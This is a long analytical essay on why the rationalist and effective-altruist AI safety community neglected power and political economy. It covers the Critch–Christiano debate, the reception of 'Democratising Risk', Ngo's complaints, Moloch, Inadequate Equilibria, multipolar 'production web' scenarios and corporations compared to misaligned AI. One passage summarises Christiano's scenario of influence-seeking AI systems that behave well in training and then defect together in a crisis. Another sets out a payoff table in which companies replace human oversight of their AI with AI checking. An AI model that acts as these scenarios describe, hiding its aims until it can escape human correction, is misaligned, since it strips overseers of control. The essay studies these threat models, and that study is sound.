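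Critch refers to one clear case of the effect he had in mind. A LessWrong user had written that the essay put them off talking about politics for many years. The user had taken Yudkowsky's remark about discussants who are "already rational" to mean that nobody should discuss politics, since nobody is perfectly rational. By the time of the post, the user had, or expected to have, some influence over policy, and thought they would have reached that position earlier without the essay. They blamed their own careless reading. A commenter agreed that the effect was harmful but thought very few people had read the essay that way.

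Critch also speculates that all this filters the membership, attracting people who dislike politics or find it hard. He says at least five people he respects in the community had told him they find it difficult to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagree with them. This is weak evidence, since the sample is small and plenty of people outside the community would say the same. Stronger evidence is that LessWrong's moderators wanted a filter to keep away people who care mostly about politics. The filter presumably also kept away some people who know a lot about politics.

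The post gives two other causes that don't involve dislike of politics. One is MIRI's early decision to start with a single AI serving a single person. The other is a habit of treating a problem as unreal until somebody can say what a solution would look like. Critch had watched outsiders dismiss MIRI's work this way for years, and he thought his own community was now dismissing the problem of getting AI systems to cooperate for the same reason. He hoped a 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues, which set out open problems in that area, would help.

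The 2026 LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* supports this last cause. It discusses how AI could let a small group escape everyone else's control, and estimates that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full-time. It also reports that most people seem to agree the problem is a large concern, but many aren't sure what to do about it. The post uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, and describes economic power as the hardest of the four for technical people to do anything about. A taboo doesn't explain the shortage of people very well, since by 2026 a LessWrong writer could discuss power openly and in a sociologist's terms.

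### Fear of manipulation

In the comments Critch drew a causal sketch to explain how a community could be good at reasoning and still have a weakness about power. It starts from the fear, disgust or anger that people feel at being manipulated:

1. Fear of manipulation makes people more committed to thinking well, which Critch considers healthy.
2. Commitment to thinking well makes them better at thinking about power. Critch believes this is why rationalists outperform mainstream AI researchers on the subject.
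3. In many people the same fear turns into avoidance of the topic, which makes them worse at it. They see people choosing actions in order to shift power, experience that as manipulation, and end up avoiding the study of power as well.
4. These effects make it easy for a bubble to form, in which people ignore power among and around AI systems and rely on one well-aligned AI to save the world.

Critch wanted rationalists to be calmer about manipulation and to make room for writing about AI systems that must serve many parties at once. He did not want them to care less about reasoning. He also listed disdain for people skilled at power among his variables, and said elsewhere in the comment that he mostly saw disdain when he brought up such skills, but he left it out of the four steps.

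In Critch's sketch, fear could make rationalists better at analysing power (step 2) or worse at it (step 3), and he does not say which effect is stronger. The sketch can therefore explain either result. One could test it by comparing rationalists who care equally about reasoning but differ in how much they fear manipulation, to see whether the more fearful ones know less about power. Critch had only his impressions of people he knew.

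### Christiano's distinction

Christiano thought Critch had conflated two activities. The first is studying the dynamics of conflict and how they affect everybody's ability to get things that everybody wants. The second is working out how actions shift the balance of power and how one should try to shift it. Asking why two AI companies would both cut corners on safety is an example of the first, and asking how to make sure the better company wins is an example of the second. Christiano thought that people in alignment do a lot of the first and avoid the second, and that nearly all the causes Critch gave explain only why they avoid the second.

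He made a rough estimate that under 2% of the work in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, was about situations with more than one AI system. He guessed that the share was 10% to 20% in the rationalist and EA communities. He counted game theory among AIs, schemes for aligning an AI with several people, bargaining, protocols for cooperation, and designs that let one organisation give assurances to another. He wasn't sure of the figure for the two communities, but said he would be surprised if anyone could get it below 10%. He also thought they were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment.

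These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Most machine-learning researchers are trying to make systems work, so a low share at their main conference is expected, and a small share of a very large conference may still be more papers. A more serious problem is that everything on Christiano's list of technical work is about bargaining and cooperation between AI systems or their owners, and hardly any of it explains how a company gets a law changed. Even if the 10% to 20% figure is right, there could be almost no work on political economy.

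Christiano's point about the evidence is much stronger. He observed that Yudkowsky was complaining about Musk acting to change which group would get power, not about people analysing such contests. LessWrong users mostly invoke *Politics is the Mind-Killer* when somebody starts a political fight. People who can't think about topics on which their friends disagree will struggle with the question of who ought to have power, but that needn't stop them from studying how conflicts unfold. Christiano accepted that people who dislike doing politics may come to dislike talking about it too. Still, he found "a missing link" between Critch's causes and any neglect of the study of conflict, which is a fair objection. Critch answered with the generalisation in step 3 of his sketch, which he thought was probably at work in many people but did not demonstrate.

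Christiano agreed that the community avoids trying to shift the balance of power, and said that he had chosen to avoid it himself. He looks for outcomes that every side would prefer, where he thinks extra effort does more good. He also wanted to protect alignment research, because in his experience arguments about who should have power derail conversations about the research perhaps ten times as often as discussion of conflict does. Critch agreed that rationalists think about these matters more than the average AI researcher, and said the criticism did not apply to Christiano.

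But Critch said he had meant to compare rationalists with the people who will shape the future, not with AI researchers. He said the most skilled of those people spend their time shifting the balance of power. This removes much of the disagreement, since a group could well understand power better than machine-learning researchers do but less well than senior politicians do. It also makes the politics norm less necessary as an explanation, because almost any group of programmers and mathematicians would understand power less well than senior politicians, whatever its forum rules.

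### Where the neglected subjects fall

Christiano's distinction can be applied to the three subjects that rationalists supposedly neglected. Market-driven failure belongs with the study of conflict. When competition pushes companies to switch off a safety feature, every company might prefer that none of them did, and a writer can explain this without taking sides. If Christiano is right, rationalists should have written plenty about this kind of failure.

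Institutional erosion is a mixed case because everyone loses something but some people also gain. Everyone has some interest in public comment that reflects what the public thinks, so a general account of how AI undermines it describes a shared loss. An account of the Southern California vote, though, has to identify who gained from the 20,000 messages.

Political economy fits the distinction worst. A study of what AI companies get for their campaign money is about shifts in the balance of power, but the researcher may not want to cause any. Christiano's second category includes both thinking about such shifts and trying to bring them about, so it puts this descriptive work among the activities he says the community avoids. Critch's version is better here because it separates thinking about how power works from thinking about what to do and from doing it. He claimed a weakness in all three.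 If the norm did spread beyond party quarrels, it probably did the most damage in political economy.

Some of the comments under the post offer some evidence on whether the damage went further. One user searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", steps that rivals take to reassure each other that neither is about to attack. Such measures clearly benefit both sides, so Christiano's account predicts some interest in them. The search produced five results, of which two were the user's own comments and two were incidental mentions in bibliographies. A search for one diplomatic phrase will miss discussions of the same idea in other words, but five results is very few for a community that worried so much about arms races.

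Another commenter liked Critch's argument but wanted him to write "bargaining dynamics" instead of "power dynamics". The latter phrase, the commenter wrote, "will correctly cause a bunch of people to dismiss it" unread. The commenter argued that "power", as political scientists use it, may help explain statistics but gets in the way of understanding a mechanism. Someone replied that power is partly recursive: A is powerful because B obeys A, and B obeys because A is powerful, so models of bargaining miss a good deal. A third person thought the economist Thomas Schelling had already dealt with such cases. The first comment is the closest thing in the discussion to direct evidence that the avoidance had reached power as a subject, because a sympathetic reader expected others to reject a post over the word "power" and approved. But it suggests a preference for one theory over another at least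 as much as a fear of politics.

Reluctance to discuss power also exists outside rationalist circles. On the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a guest recalled that reviewers of earlier papers had said something like "don't name power", even in interdisciplinary areas of computing. The guest attributed this to pressure not to criticise one's own community.

Several readers explained their own choices without mentioning politics. One worked on getting AI systems to have the intended goals because he had something intelligent to say about that, but not about how a competitive world would use them. Another left such questions to governance researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. A third thought it was a sufficient explanation that problems with many parties are harder, so fewer people attempt them, and noted that explicitly political posts about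 voting theory had been popular on LessWrong.

One commenter attributed the neglect of power to temperament, using Scott Alexander's distinction between mistake theory and conflict theory. Mistake theorists treat political disagreements as errors that discussion can correct, while conflict theorists treat them as struggles between opposed interests. The commenter thought rationalists and effective altruists lean strongly towards mistake theory, partly because it lets them avoid the thought that some people can't be reasoned with. If so, they would be biased against believing that power matters much, because that belief would mean dialogue sometimes fails however well they conduct it. Someone else found this surprising, because the community's stock warning about an AI that only wants to make paperclips describes a huge imbalance of power in which the stronger party is making a mistake.

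### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

Later in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a related complaint about the whole study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021), they argued that the field's dominant approach seems to assume that dangers arise "naturally and apolitically" from technological progress that nobody can stop. Researchers therefore study a list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and pay less attention to the political and economic forces that produce them.

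Cremer and Kemp acknowledged a more sophisticated version of this view, in which military and economic competition selects the technologies that give someone an advantage. They thought this version had the same result, because its adherents still dismiss the option of stopping a technology. This exposes a gap in Christiano's defence, since people can study competition closely and still treat it as fixed, without asking who benefits from it or who could change it. To illustrate the missing kind of explanation, Cremer and Kemp pointed to the early industrial revolution, when water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. They wrote that factory owners adopted steam anyway because they could put the engines in towns, where there were many desperate workers.

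In an EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described what she and her co-author went through to publish the paper. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers were generous and improved the paper, but others accused the pair of bad intentions, and the two "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in the disputes. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the field would lose its funding if EA donors were offended. Cremer said she did not know if those fears were justified. She also wrote that reviewers had demanded far more proof of their paper than of papers that seemed less "political".

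Several funders replied in the thread. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund in-depth critical work. A grantmaker said such criticism wouldn't count against the pair or their institutions in his decisions. Another told them that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the largest EA funder, and the head of EA Funds said the fund was interested in paying for critiques. An anonymous commenter was not reassured, and said disagreeing openly would probably end their chances of a job or grant from an EA organisation.

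The paper also had weaknesses. In the most detailed criticism, a commenter said it was poorly argued because it took on too much, and that it attacked the policy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones without ever giving the case for it. Others thought it was unfair to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had discussed mass surveillance as a response to a hypothetical danger and had written at length about its risks. Cremer replied that a critique of a whole approach had to be broad, and that what mattered was how readers would take Bostrom's proposal. A more sympathetic commenter, who recommends grants, said the paper had persuaded him to put less weight on the idea that technology develops inevitably. His example of an indirect risk was an economy of automated systems "gradually losing alignment with collective humanity", which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues argued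 three years later.

Torres, the critic of rationalism and EA, later said they had co-written an earlier version of the paper, and a commenter asked whether this explained the hostility. Cremer answered that Torres and Kemp had written an early draft, which she first saw in December 2020, and that the three had parted over tone and content. She said the hostile reviewers she had described had read a completely different paper and knew nothing of the early draft.

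By 2023 critics within EA were citing the episode as evidence that the movement does not welcome deep criticism, as in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. On this point they were repeating Cremer's account, so it remains one case. It is good evidence that fear of losing funding discouraged structural criticism, and could do so even though funders disowned that fear. It is much weaker evidence about the norm against political argument, because a paper with no politics in it might have met the same reaction. Cremer and Kemp had criticised the work of the field's leading figures, and Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA.

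### Ngo's complaint

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, told an EA conference in Boston in 2024 that AI safety had become a force in national politics. He argued that it could now do damage on the scale of the environmental movement's mistakes, such as opposing nuclear power, and therefore needed "high-quality sociopolitical thinking" about the coming decades. He said effective altruists were good at thinking about the long-term future of AI, but somehow the next 20 years of politics did not feel as relevant to them.

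Ngo offered a model and asked people to improve on it. He thought two forces were shaping the world: technology multiplies what talented people can achieve, and bureaucracy keeps growing. People who worry most about technology's effect tend to see AI risk as a risk of anarchy and want central control, while those who worry most about bureaucracy see it as a risk of concentrated power and want to spread AI widely. He feared that this disagreement would become entrenched along party lines.

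Listeners did engage with this and found mistakes. Ngo had attributed America's faster growth since 2000 basically to lighter regulation. A commenter replied that the American economy had grown by about 55% and the European Union's by 35%, but that America's population had grown by about 20% and Europe's by only 5%. With the same growth per person but Europe's population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), which leaves almost no difference to attribute to regulation. Another commenter objected that Ngo had linked the fear of concentrated power to Republicans, when the American left had been attacking the power of technology companies for years.

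Ngo later wrote that LessWrong did not feel like a place where he could make progress on politics with other people. Readers had been polite about a recent political post of his, but many had voted that they disagreed with it. He compared them to the machine-learning researchers of the 2010s, who would admit when questioned that an AI might one day improve itself, then go back to work as if nothing had changed. He thought people in AI safety could similarly admit that a taboo claim might be true, but that mental blocks kept them from pursuing its implications.

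Most of those who replied objected to the quality of the argument. One had disagreed because the post made a vast leap from scattered blogs and studies and relied on at least one plainly false claim. Another noted that the post covered so many topics in a small space, including ethnonationalism, intelligence and government debt, that a reader who accepted most of it might still vote against it over one of them. A third said Ngo had ignored a detailed objection about the gold standard. Ngo agreed that much of his political thinking was sloppy, and said he was giving up precision for speed. He regretted giving the Boston talk. But he recalled that machine-learning researchers had once called LessWrong's thinking about AI sloppy because it had no equations, and he believed its members had been right to continue.

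The replies don't entirely rule out a taboo. One person pointed out that some of these topics are unsafe to discuss in public, so Ngo had hinted at his claims without giving evidence, which made the post hard to engage with. But those topics were mainly race and intelligence, which are dangerous to discuss almost anywhere, so readers' caution about them is weak evidence of how they would treat a careful post on who owns AI companies.

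Further down the thread, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky and many other rationalists know the world is full of coordination failures but seem to accept this as a brute fact. Ngo wanted to trace the historical forces that had made governments less capable than they once were, and the social principles that keep them that way.

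## The economic reasoning the community did allow

Ngo concedes in his complaint that rationalists know the world is full of coordination failures, outcomes that are bad for everyone and that no participant can escape alone. From 2014 on, some of the community's most prominent members published essays on markets and institutions that fail in this way. Several of the essays were about AI, and dozens of later posts link to them. They are the best evidence against Critch's diagnosis of a blind spot, because a community that could not think about structural failure would not have produced them. They also help identify more exactly what was missing.

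### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asked who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them, and answered, in effect, that nobody does. He personified the system as Moloch, an ancient god whose name he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He thought that pretending a system has a mind helps people notice how little it behaves like one.

His clearest example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms:

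1. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. With all 1,000 polluting, nobody earns anything.
2. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, every farm earns $700.
3. One farmer switches his filter off. He now earns $999 and the others earn $699.
4. The others copy him. Once 400 filters are off, the farms without filters earn $600, which is less than they made when everyone filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300.
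5. The farmers sign a pact to use filters. The first one to break it earns $999, and the process starts again.

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, while the other 999 farms lose $999 in total. Economists call the cost to the other farms an externality, and they usually propose a tax or a rule that makes the polluter pay it.

Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, cancer, scientific publishing and governments that cut taxes to attract business. One reader's notes, *Meditations on meditations on Moloch*, quote his general rule that when people compete for one thing, somebody eventually gets the chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse "die out".

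He thought four things had kept this process from destroying everything people care about: spare resources, physical limits (even a slave has to sleep), the need of companies and governments to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken several of them. Once robots outperform most people, those people can't sell their labor and have little to spend, so companies have no reason to serve them. A decade later, Kulveit and colleagues built their argument around the same dependence of institutions on people.

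Alexander hoped that destructive competition would be ended by a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that would put human values first and keep everything else in check. He did not look to ordinary politics for this. An authoritarian state might suppress such competition at home, but he expected it to lose to rivals abroad. Anyone who reasons this way has little reason to study company ownership or the wording of laws, because either the Gardener will overrule them or competition will eliminate them.

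*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. In the fish farm example, 95% selfishness would still lead a farmer to turn off his filter, at least if it means that he values a neighbour's dollar at five cents. The $999 this costs his neighbours would weigh about $50 with him, much less than the $299 he gains. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents to leave the filter on. But even a completely selfish farmer would vote for a law that forces everyone to filter, since it would bring him $700 a month instead of nothing. Whether he can get such a law depends on who governs the lake, and the example has no government in it.

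Many commentators on Ginsberg's poem take Moloch to be capitalism. In a passage quoted in the slide deck *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, Alexander said he thought capitalism was a big part of it but did not quite fit. His pattern had to cover cancer cells as well as companies, so it could not depend on who owns what. He came closer to discussing the economy itself in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), where he went beyond the worry about robots and jobs to imagine corporations that run themselves. Their economy would be like a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer land with more resources.

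### Inadequate equilibria

Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about how to guess where a society will fail at something most of its members want. He sorts the causes into three groups. The people making a decision may not benefit from making it well. People who know something may be unable to convince those who need to know it. And a society may settle into a bad Nash equilibrium, where no one can do better by changing only their own behavior, although everyone would be better off in a different equilibrium.

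His main case is the intravenous formula that American hospitals gave to babies whose bowels did not work. Its fat had come from soybean oil since 1961. In a trial he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the country could provide the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

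Yudkowsky traces the delay through several institutions. Nobody had run a large study, partly because scientific journals credit those who make a discovery and give little credit to those who confirm it. Universities hire people who publish in those journals, so few scientists can ignore them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to approve the alternative. Politicians had little to gain by reforming the agency, since American elections leave voters choosing between two parties, and journalists treat anyone who talks about redesigning the system as unserious.

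This book is evidence against the claim that rationalists never wrote about law or named institutions. Yudkowsky criticises the FDA by name, as well as the publisher Elsevier for charging high prices for work done mostly by volunteers. He explains how a party can draw voting districts to waste its opponents' votes, and how a profession can use licensing laws to keep out cheaper competitors.

The licensing example also shows how this way of thinking tends to recast a conflict between two groups as a failure that everyone shares. Yudkowsky imagines carpenters who get lawmakers to require a long apprenticeship of anyone who makes a chair. He classes this as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He then classes capture as a commons problem, because no single citizen has enough reason to fight it, and the commons problem as a coordination problem.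 The citizens do have a coordination problem, but the carpenters profit from the law and would fight to keep it.

Much of the book is a dialogue, and the character who blames a "medical-industrial complex" is called Simplicio, after the slow-witted Aristotelian in Galileo's *Dialogue*. A cynical economist rightly corrects his conspiracy theories, while admitting that concentrated interests get laws passed for their own benefit. But Yudkowsky mainly wanted to teach readers when they can expect to do better than the experts, and he spends much less time on how anyone might defeat the carpenters.

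### Getting what you measure

Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. In his example, trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the existing gap between what institutions can measure and what people want from them.

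For a while this looks like progress. A company uses AI to raise profits, and its customers benefit. The police use it to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. As the AI improves, manipulating customers, capturing regulators and hiding police failures become some of the easiest ways to improve the numbers. People notice and choose better measures, until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and thought there might never be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

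The second half of the post is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Performing well in training serves that goal, so training may select for such systems by accident. They would be useful and well behaved until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when many could fail or defect together and people could not recover.

Christiano wrote that in the short run the loss of control would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. But he presented both halves of the post as the main dangers *if* researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. On this account, the political failure results from a technical one, so a technical researcher can conclude from the post that more technical research is the most useful response.

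### Many systems, many owners

Critch disputed that conclusion. He and David Krueger argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had studied one person giving instructions to one AI system. They did not expect that arrangement to last, because once such a system works, its makers can sell copies, rivals can imitate it, outsiders will want a share of control, and the makers may disagree about how to use it.

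Critch and Krueger list the economic displacement of humans as one danger. Idealistic people might set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Such corporations could spread to mining and forestry until together they could sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it. People would then have nothing to trade, and so no leverage over what the corporations did. The corporations' waste or use of resources could make the planet uninhabitable, even though no single person or company had decided to build such an economy. Critch and Krueger wanted ways to keep humans economically relevant.

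Critch and Krueger also list the danger that discussion of existential risk from AI could become as partisan as discussion of climate change, and get worse as a result. LessWrong users had defended the politics norm on similar grounds, but Critch and Krueger raise this worry two pages after discussing corporate power, and evidently see no contradiction in raising both.

Critch illustrated displacement with a story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, in what Critch calls a "production web", and sell people such cheap goods that it is hard to bring a case against them. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend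 too much on the companies to shut them down.

Critch then retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries give way. Critch calls a process "robust" if it recovers when somebody interferes with it, and "agent-agnostic" if it does not much matter who carries out which step. A group of people walking to a restaurant has both properties. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Making one company safer would not stop a process like this, so Critch also wanted to reduce the competitive pressure.

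One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade in the same web, and it is not obvious why it would end up acting against them. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone dies, but it does not address what happens to people who own no shares.

Later work on disempowerment starts from these essays. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, and at least three posts on the subject from 2025 and 2026 link to Christiano's. *Gradual Disempowerment* shares Alexander and Critch's idea that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and Christiano's idea that AI will be better at collecting rewards that were already badly chosen. It adds an account of why institutions had served people in the first place, and drops Christiano's assumption that alignment fails.

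### A race in numbers

A small table can show the argument that these essays share. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year from similar AI services, and each pays staff to check what its AI does. A company that hands the checking to another AI saves $3 million a year in wages but makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident at either company would drive customers away from both. For every company that automates, this added risk costs each company an expected $2 million a year. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

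| | B keeps human oversight | B automates oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human oversight** | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| **A automates oversight** | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

If B keeps its staff, A earns $11 million by automating and $10 million by not automating. If B automates, A earns $9 million by automating and $8 million by not automating. Each company therefore earns more by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and earn $9 million, when both would have earned $10 million if neither had automated. The result is worse with more competitors. With five companies, each still gains $1 million by automating, but once all five have done it, each earns only $3 million (10 + 3 − 5 × 2).

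Someone who studied political economy would want to know where these numbers came from, including who owns the companies. Together the companies earn 20 if both keep their staff, 19 if one automates and 18 if both do. An investor who owned both would tell the managers to keep their staff, and the race would end without any new law.

The table leaves out the staff, who lose $6 million in wages when both companies automate and save $3 million each. It also assumes that the companies bear the losses from their accidents. Suppose the law limits their liability and customers have nowhere else to go. The same expected loss, $8 million a year if both automate, then falls on the public. Each company earns $10 million with staff and $13 million without, whatever its rival does, so both automate and both are better off. This is no longer a coordination failure, because the companies get what they want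 at other people's expense. An investor who owned both would now want them to automate faster.

Which kind of problem this is depends on the law, so a researcher would need to know who wrote it and who could change it. In the first version, a fine of slightly more than $1 million a year for automating would stop the race, and the companies should welcome it because their profits would rise from $9 million to $10 million. In the second version, the fine would have to exceed $3 million and would cut profits from $13 million to $10 million, so the companies would have good reason to fund politicians who would block it. The rival super PACs of 2026 suggest that real companies don't all see themselves in the same position.

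*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, lists reforms that would change such a table. Forcing companies to pay for the damage they do, which the essay applies to energy and the environment, would turn the second version back into the first. Taxing and redistributing profits would compensate the staff and the public, but might not change what the companies do. A legal duty to people other than the majority shareholders would make managers count losses not reflected in profits. The essay also calls for strong antitrust enforcement, whose effect is harder to predict. It might give customers somewhere else to go, but it might also increase the number of competitors from two to five.

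Alexander or Critch could easily have worked all of this out. But they usually started from payoffs that were already fixed and left everyone losing, so they had no reason to examine who had set them.

### Are corporations already misaligned AI?

The community did have one public argument explicitly about capitalism. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and does terrible damage in pursuit of more of them. Chiang thought this described a company. He argued that such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and notice that its goal is foolish, and that corporations lack it too. In his view, technology executives who imagined a ruthless superintelligence were unconsciously describing how they did business themselves. Chiang wanted to rethink capitalism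 rather than abandon it, according to a passage quoted by users in a MetaFilter discussion, *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017).

Alexander answered in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and a dangerous AI would both pursue a narrow goal and neglect the rest of what people value, even when they had the relevant information. Facebook's employees know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He denied that this likeness made fears about AI absurd, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars does not make fusion power impossible.

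Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong. The worry about superintelligence came from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who was in Oxford, and Silicon Valley took it up later. As a psychiatrist, he distrusted Chiang's diagnosis of projection, because anyone can find a resemblance between people and the things they fear. Someone could link film stars' campaigns against global warming to Hollywood's harassment problem, but that wouldn't show that the climate is safe.

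He was right about all of this. The origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true, and Chiang had given little reason to think that a superintelligent AI would be harmless. Chiang had called superintelligence so poorly defined that people could imagine it as almost anything, including a mathematician who only proves theorems, but that range would include dangerous systems too.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One wrote that the essay was really about capitalism, and that "capitalism is dangerous" is no argument that AI is safe. Another thought the two dangers were connected, because the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI wanted money above all, so a less ruthless economy might produce a safer AI. This is the most useful idea in the exchange, and Alexander's post does not address it. Others defended markets. One said that every economic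 system produces perverse incentives, and that systems that rely more on state force are almost certainly worse. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two sets of rules for the same market.

Chiang later stated the claim about capitalism without the psychology. *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), a blog post, quotes his 2023 *New Yorker* article, which says that AI is dangerous insofar as it makes capitalism more powerful, and that capitalism will "do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off". This version is harder to dismiss because it is a prediction that companies will use AI to resist control. It still overstates the case, since governments sometimes break up or regulate companies against their wishes.

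A LessWrong post called *The UFAI among us* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") had already made this comparison, describing corporations as AI systems built out of people, whose goals might diverge from those people's own. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. On Arbital, a reference site he helped to create, he argued that companies beat individuals only at work that many people can divide between them. Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer, but a large company in 2010 could not have played Go much better than its best player. Companies also think no faster than their staff, and they often follow strategies that an employee can see are foolish. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, on the introductory site AISafety.info, reaches a similar view using Bostrom's categories. Corporations come closest to "collective" superintelligence, but Bostrom reserved that term for systems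 much more powerful than any existing human group.

Yudkowsky is right that companies are not superintelligent, but they can still do harm or get a law changed. His better argument is that today's corporations, unlike a misaligned AI, are restrained. Even a tobacco company consists of people, who would refuse some orders, and it has to deal with governments, rivals and a public about as clever as it is. But those restraints weaken as companies replace their staff with AI and their regulators fall behind, as happens in Critch's production web, so his argument also gives us a reason to worry about future corporations.

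### What was missing

The community had good theories of why competition makes everyone worse off, and by 2021 it had applied them to AI in some detail. It also discussed some specific institutions and laws. Yudkowsky wrote at length about the FDA, and in Critch's production web scenario, the companies escape prosecution partly because American antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard. That standard judges companies mainly by whether they harm consumers, so companies that sell everything cheaply are hard to prosecute.

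Critch takes the consumer welfare standard in antitrust law for granted. American courts adopted it in the late 1970s, under the influence of the legal scholar Robert Bork, and they or Congress could replace it. Some companies benefit from it and would defend it. A political economist would have started with the standard's origins and beneficiaries, since a different standard might let governments act before the companies become too powerful to stop. These essays use history mostly for comparisons, such as the treaty that protected the ozone layer or the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, both of which Critch and Krueger cite, and seldom to explain how the present rules came about.

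Distribution was the largest gap. Nearly all these stories end with everyone losing, so it hardly matters in them who loses first or who gains along the way. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy while working exactly as intended, because it amplifies the concentration of capital. His argument, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, requires no malfunction or malicious actor, but he begins with the people who gain.

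Critch later moved in this direction, naming an industry that he wanted to win a political contest. In comments on a 2024 post about his work in health care, he guessed that the chance of human extinction by 2050 was about 85%. He attributed 35 points to losing control of one of the first highly capable systems and another 50 to people gradually handing the economy over to machines afterwards. To prevent that handover, he wanted industries that care for humans to keep their economic power, including their power to capture regulators.

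These gaps fit the politics norm fairly well, since the forum rules favoured timeless theory and most readers already take a side on who should get the money. But a taste for abstraction would have left much the same gaps, and Yudkowsky's attacks on the FDA show that rationalists could be specific when they wanted to be.

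## What structural critics of technology had already worked out

Rationalist essays on markets seldom discussed who gains from an arrangement or how it came about. Scholars in science and technology studies had been asking both questions since long before LessWrong existed. Sociologists, historians and philosophers in this field study how people build technologies and how those technologies change people's lives. AI ethics researchers borrowed many of its ideas. AI safety researchers could have borrowed them too, though some of the ideas would have helped them much more than others.

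### Machines that take sides

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that machines and buildings can embody particular arrangements of power. By "politics" he meant power and authority in any human group, including a factory. Some technologies are political because people chose a design that settles a dispute in somebody's favour, although a different design would also have worked. Others are political because they require a certain kind of authority, or at least fit it very well, no matter who owns them.

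His best-known example of a chosen design is a set of about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Robert Moses, who ran public works in the region for decades, supposedly made them too low for buses to keep poor and black people away from his park at Jones Beach. The story is probably wrong. Joerges (1999) pointed out in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that American parkways already banned buses and trucks, that other roads led to the beaches, and that the evidence about the purpose of the bridges consists of two interviews a biographer conducted decades later.

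Winner's argument doesn't depend on the bridges. In the 1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory. The machines let him replace skilled moulders with unskilled workers, but the castings were worse and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the moulders' union was gone, as he had intended.

The tomato harvester is a better guide to AI, because nobody planned its effects. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. It cut the cost of picking by $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the harvest had grown. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the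 controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner thought that university research had favoured big farm businesses for decades.

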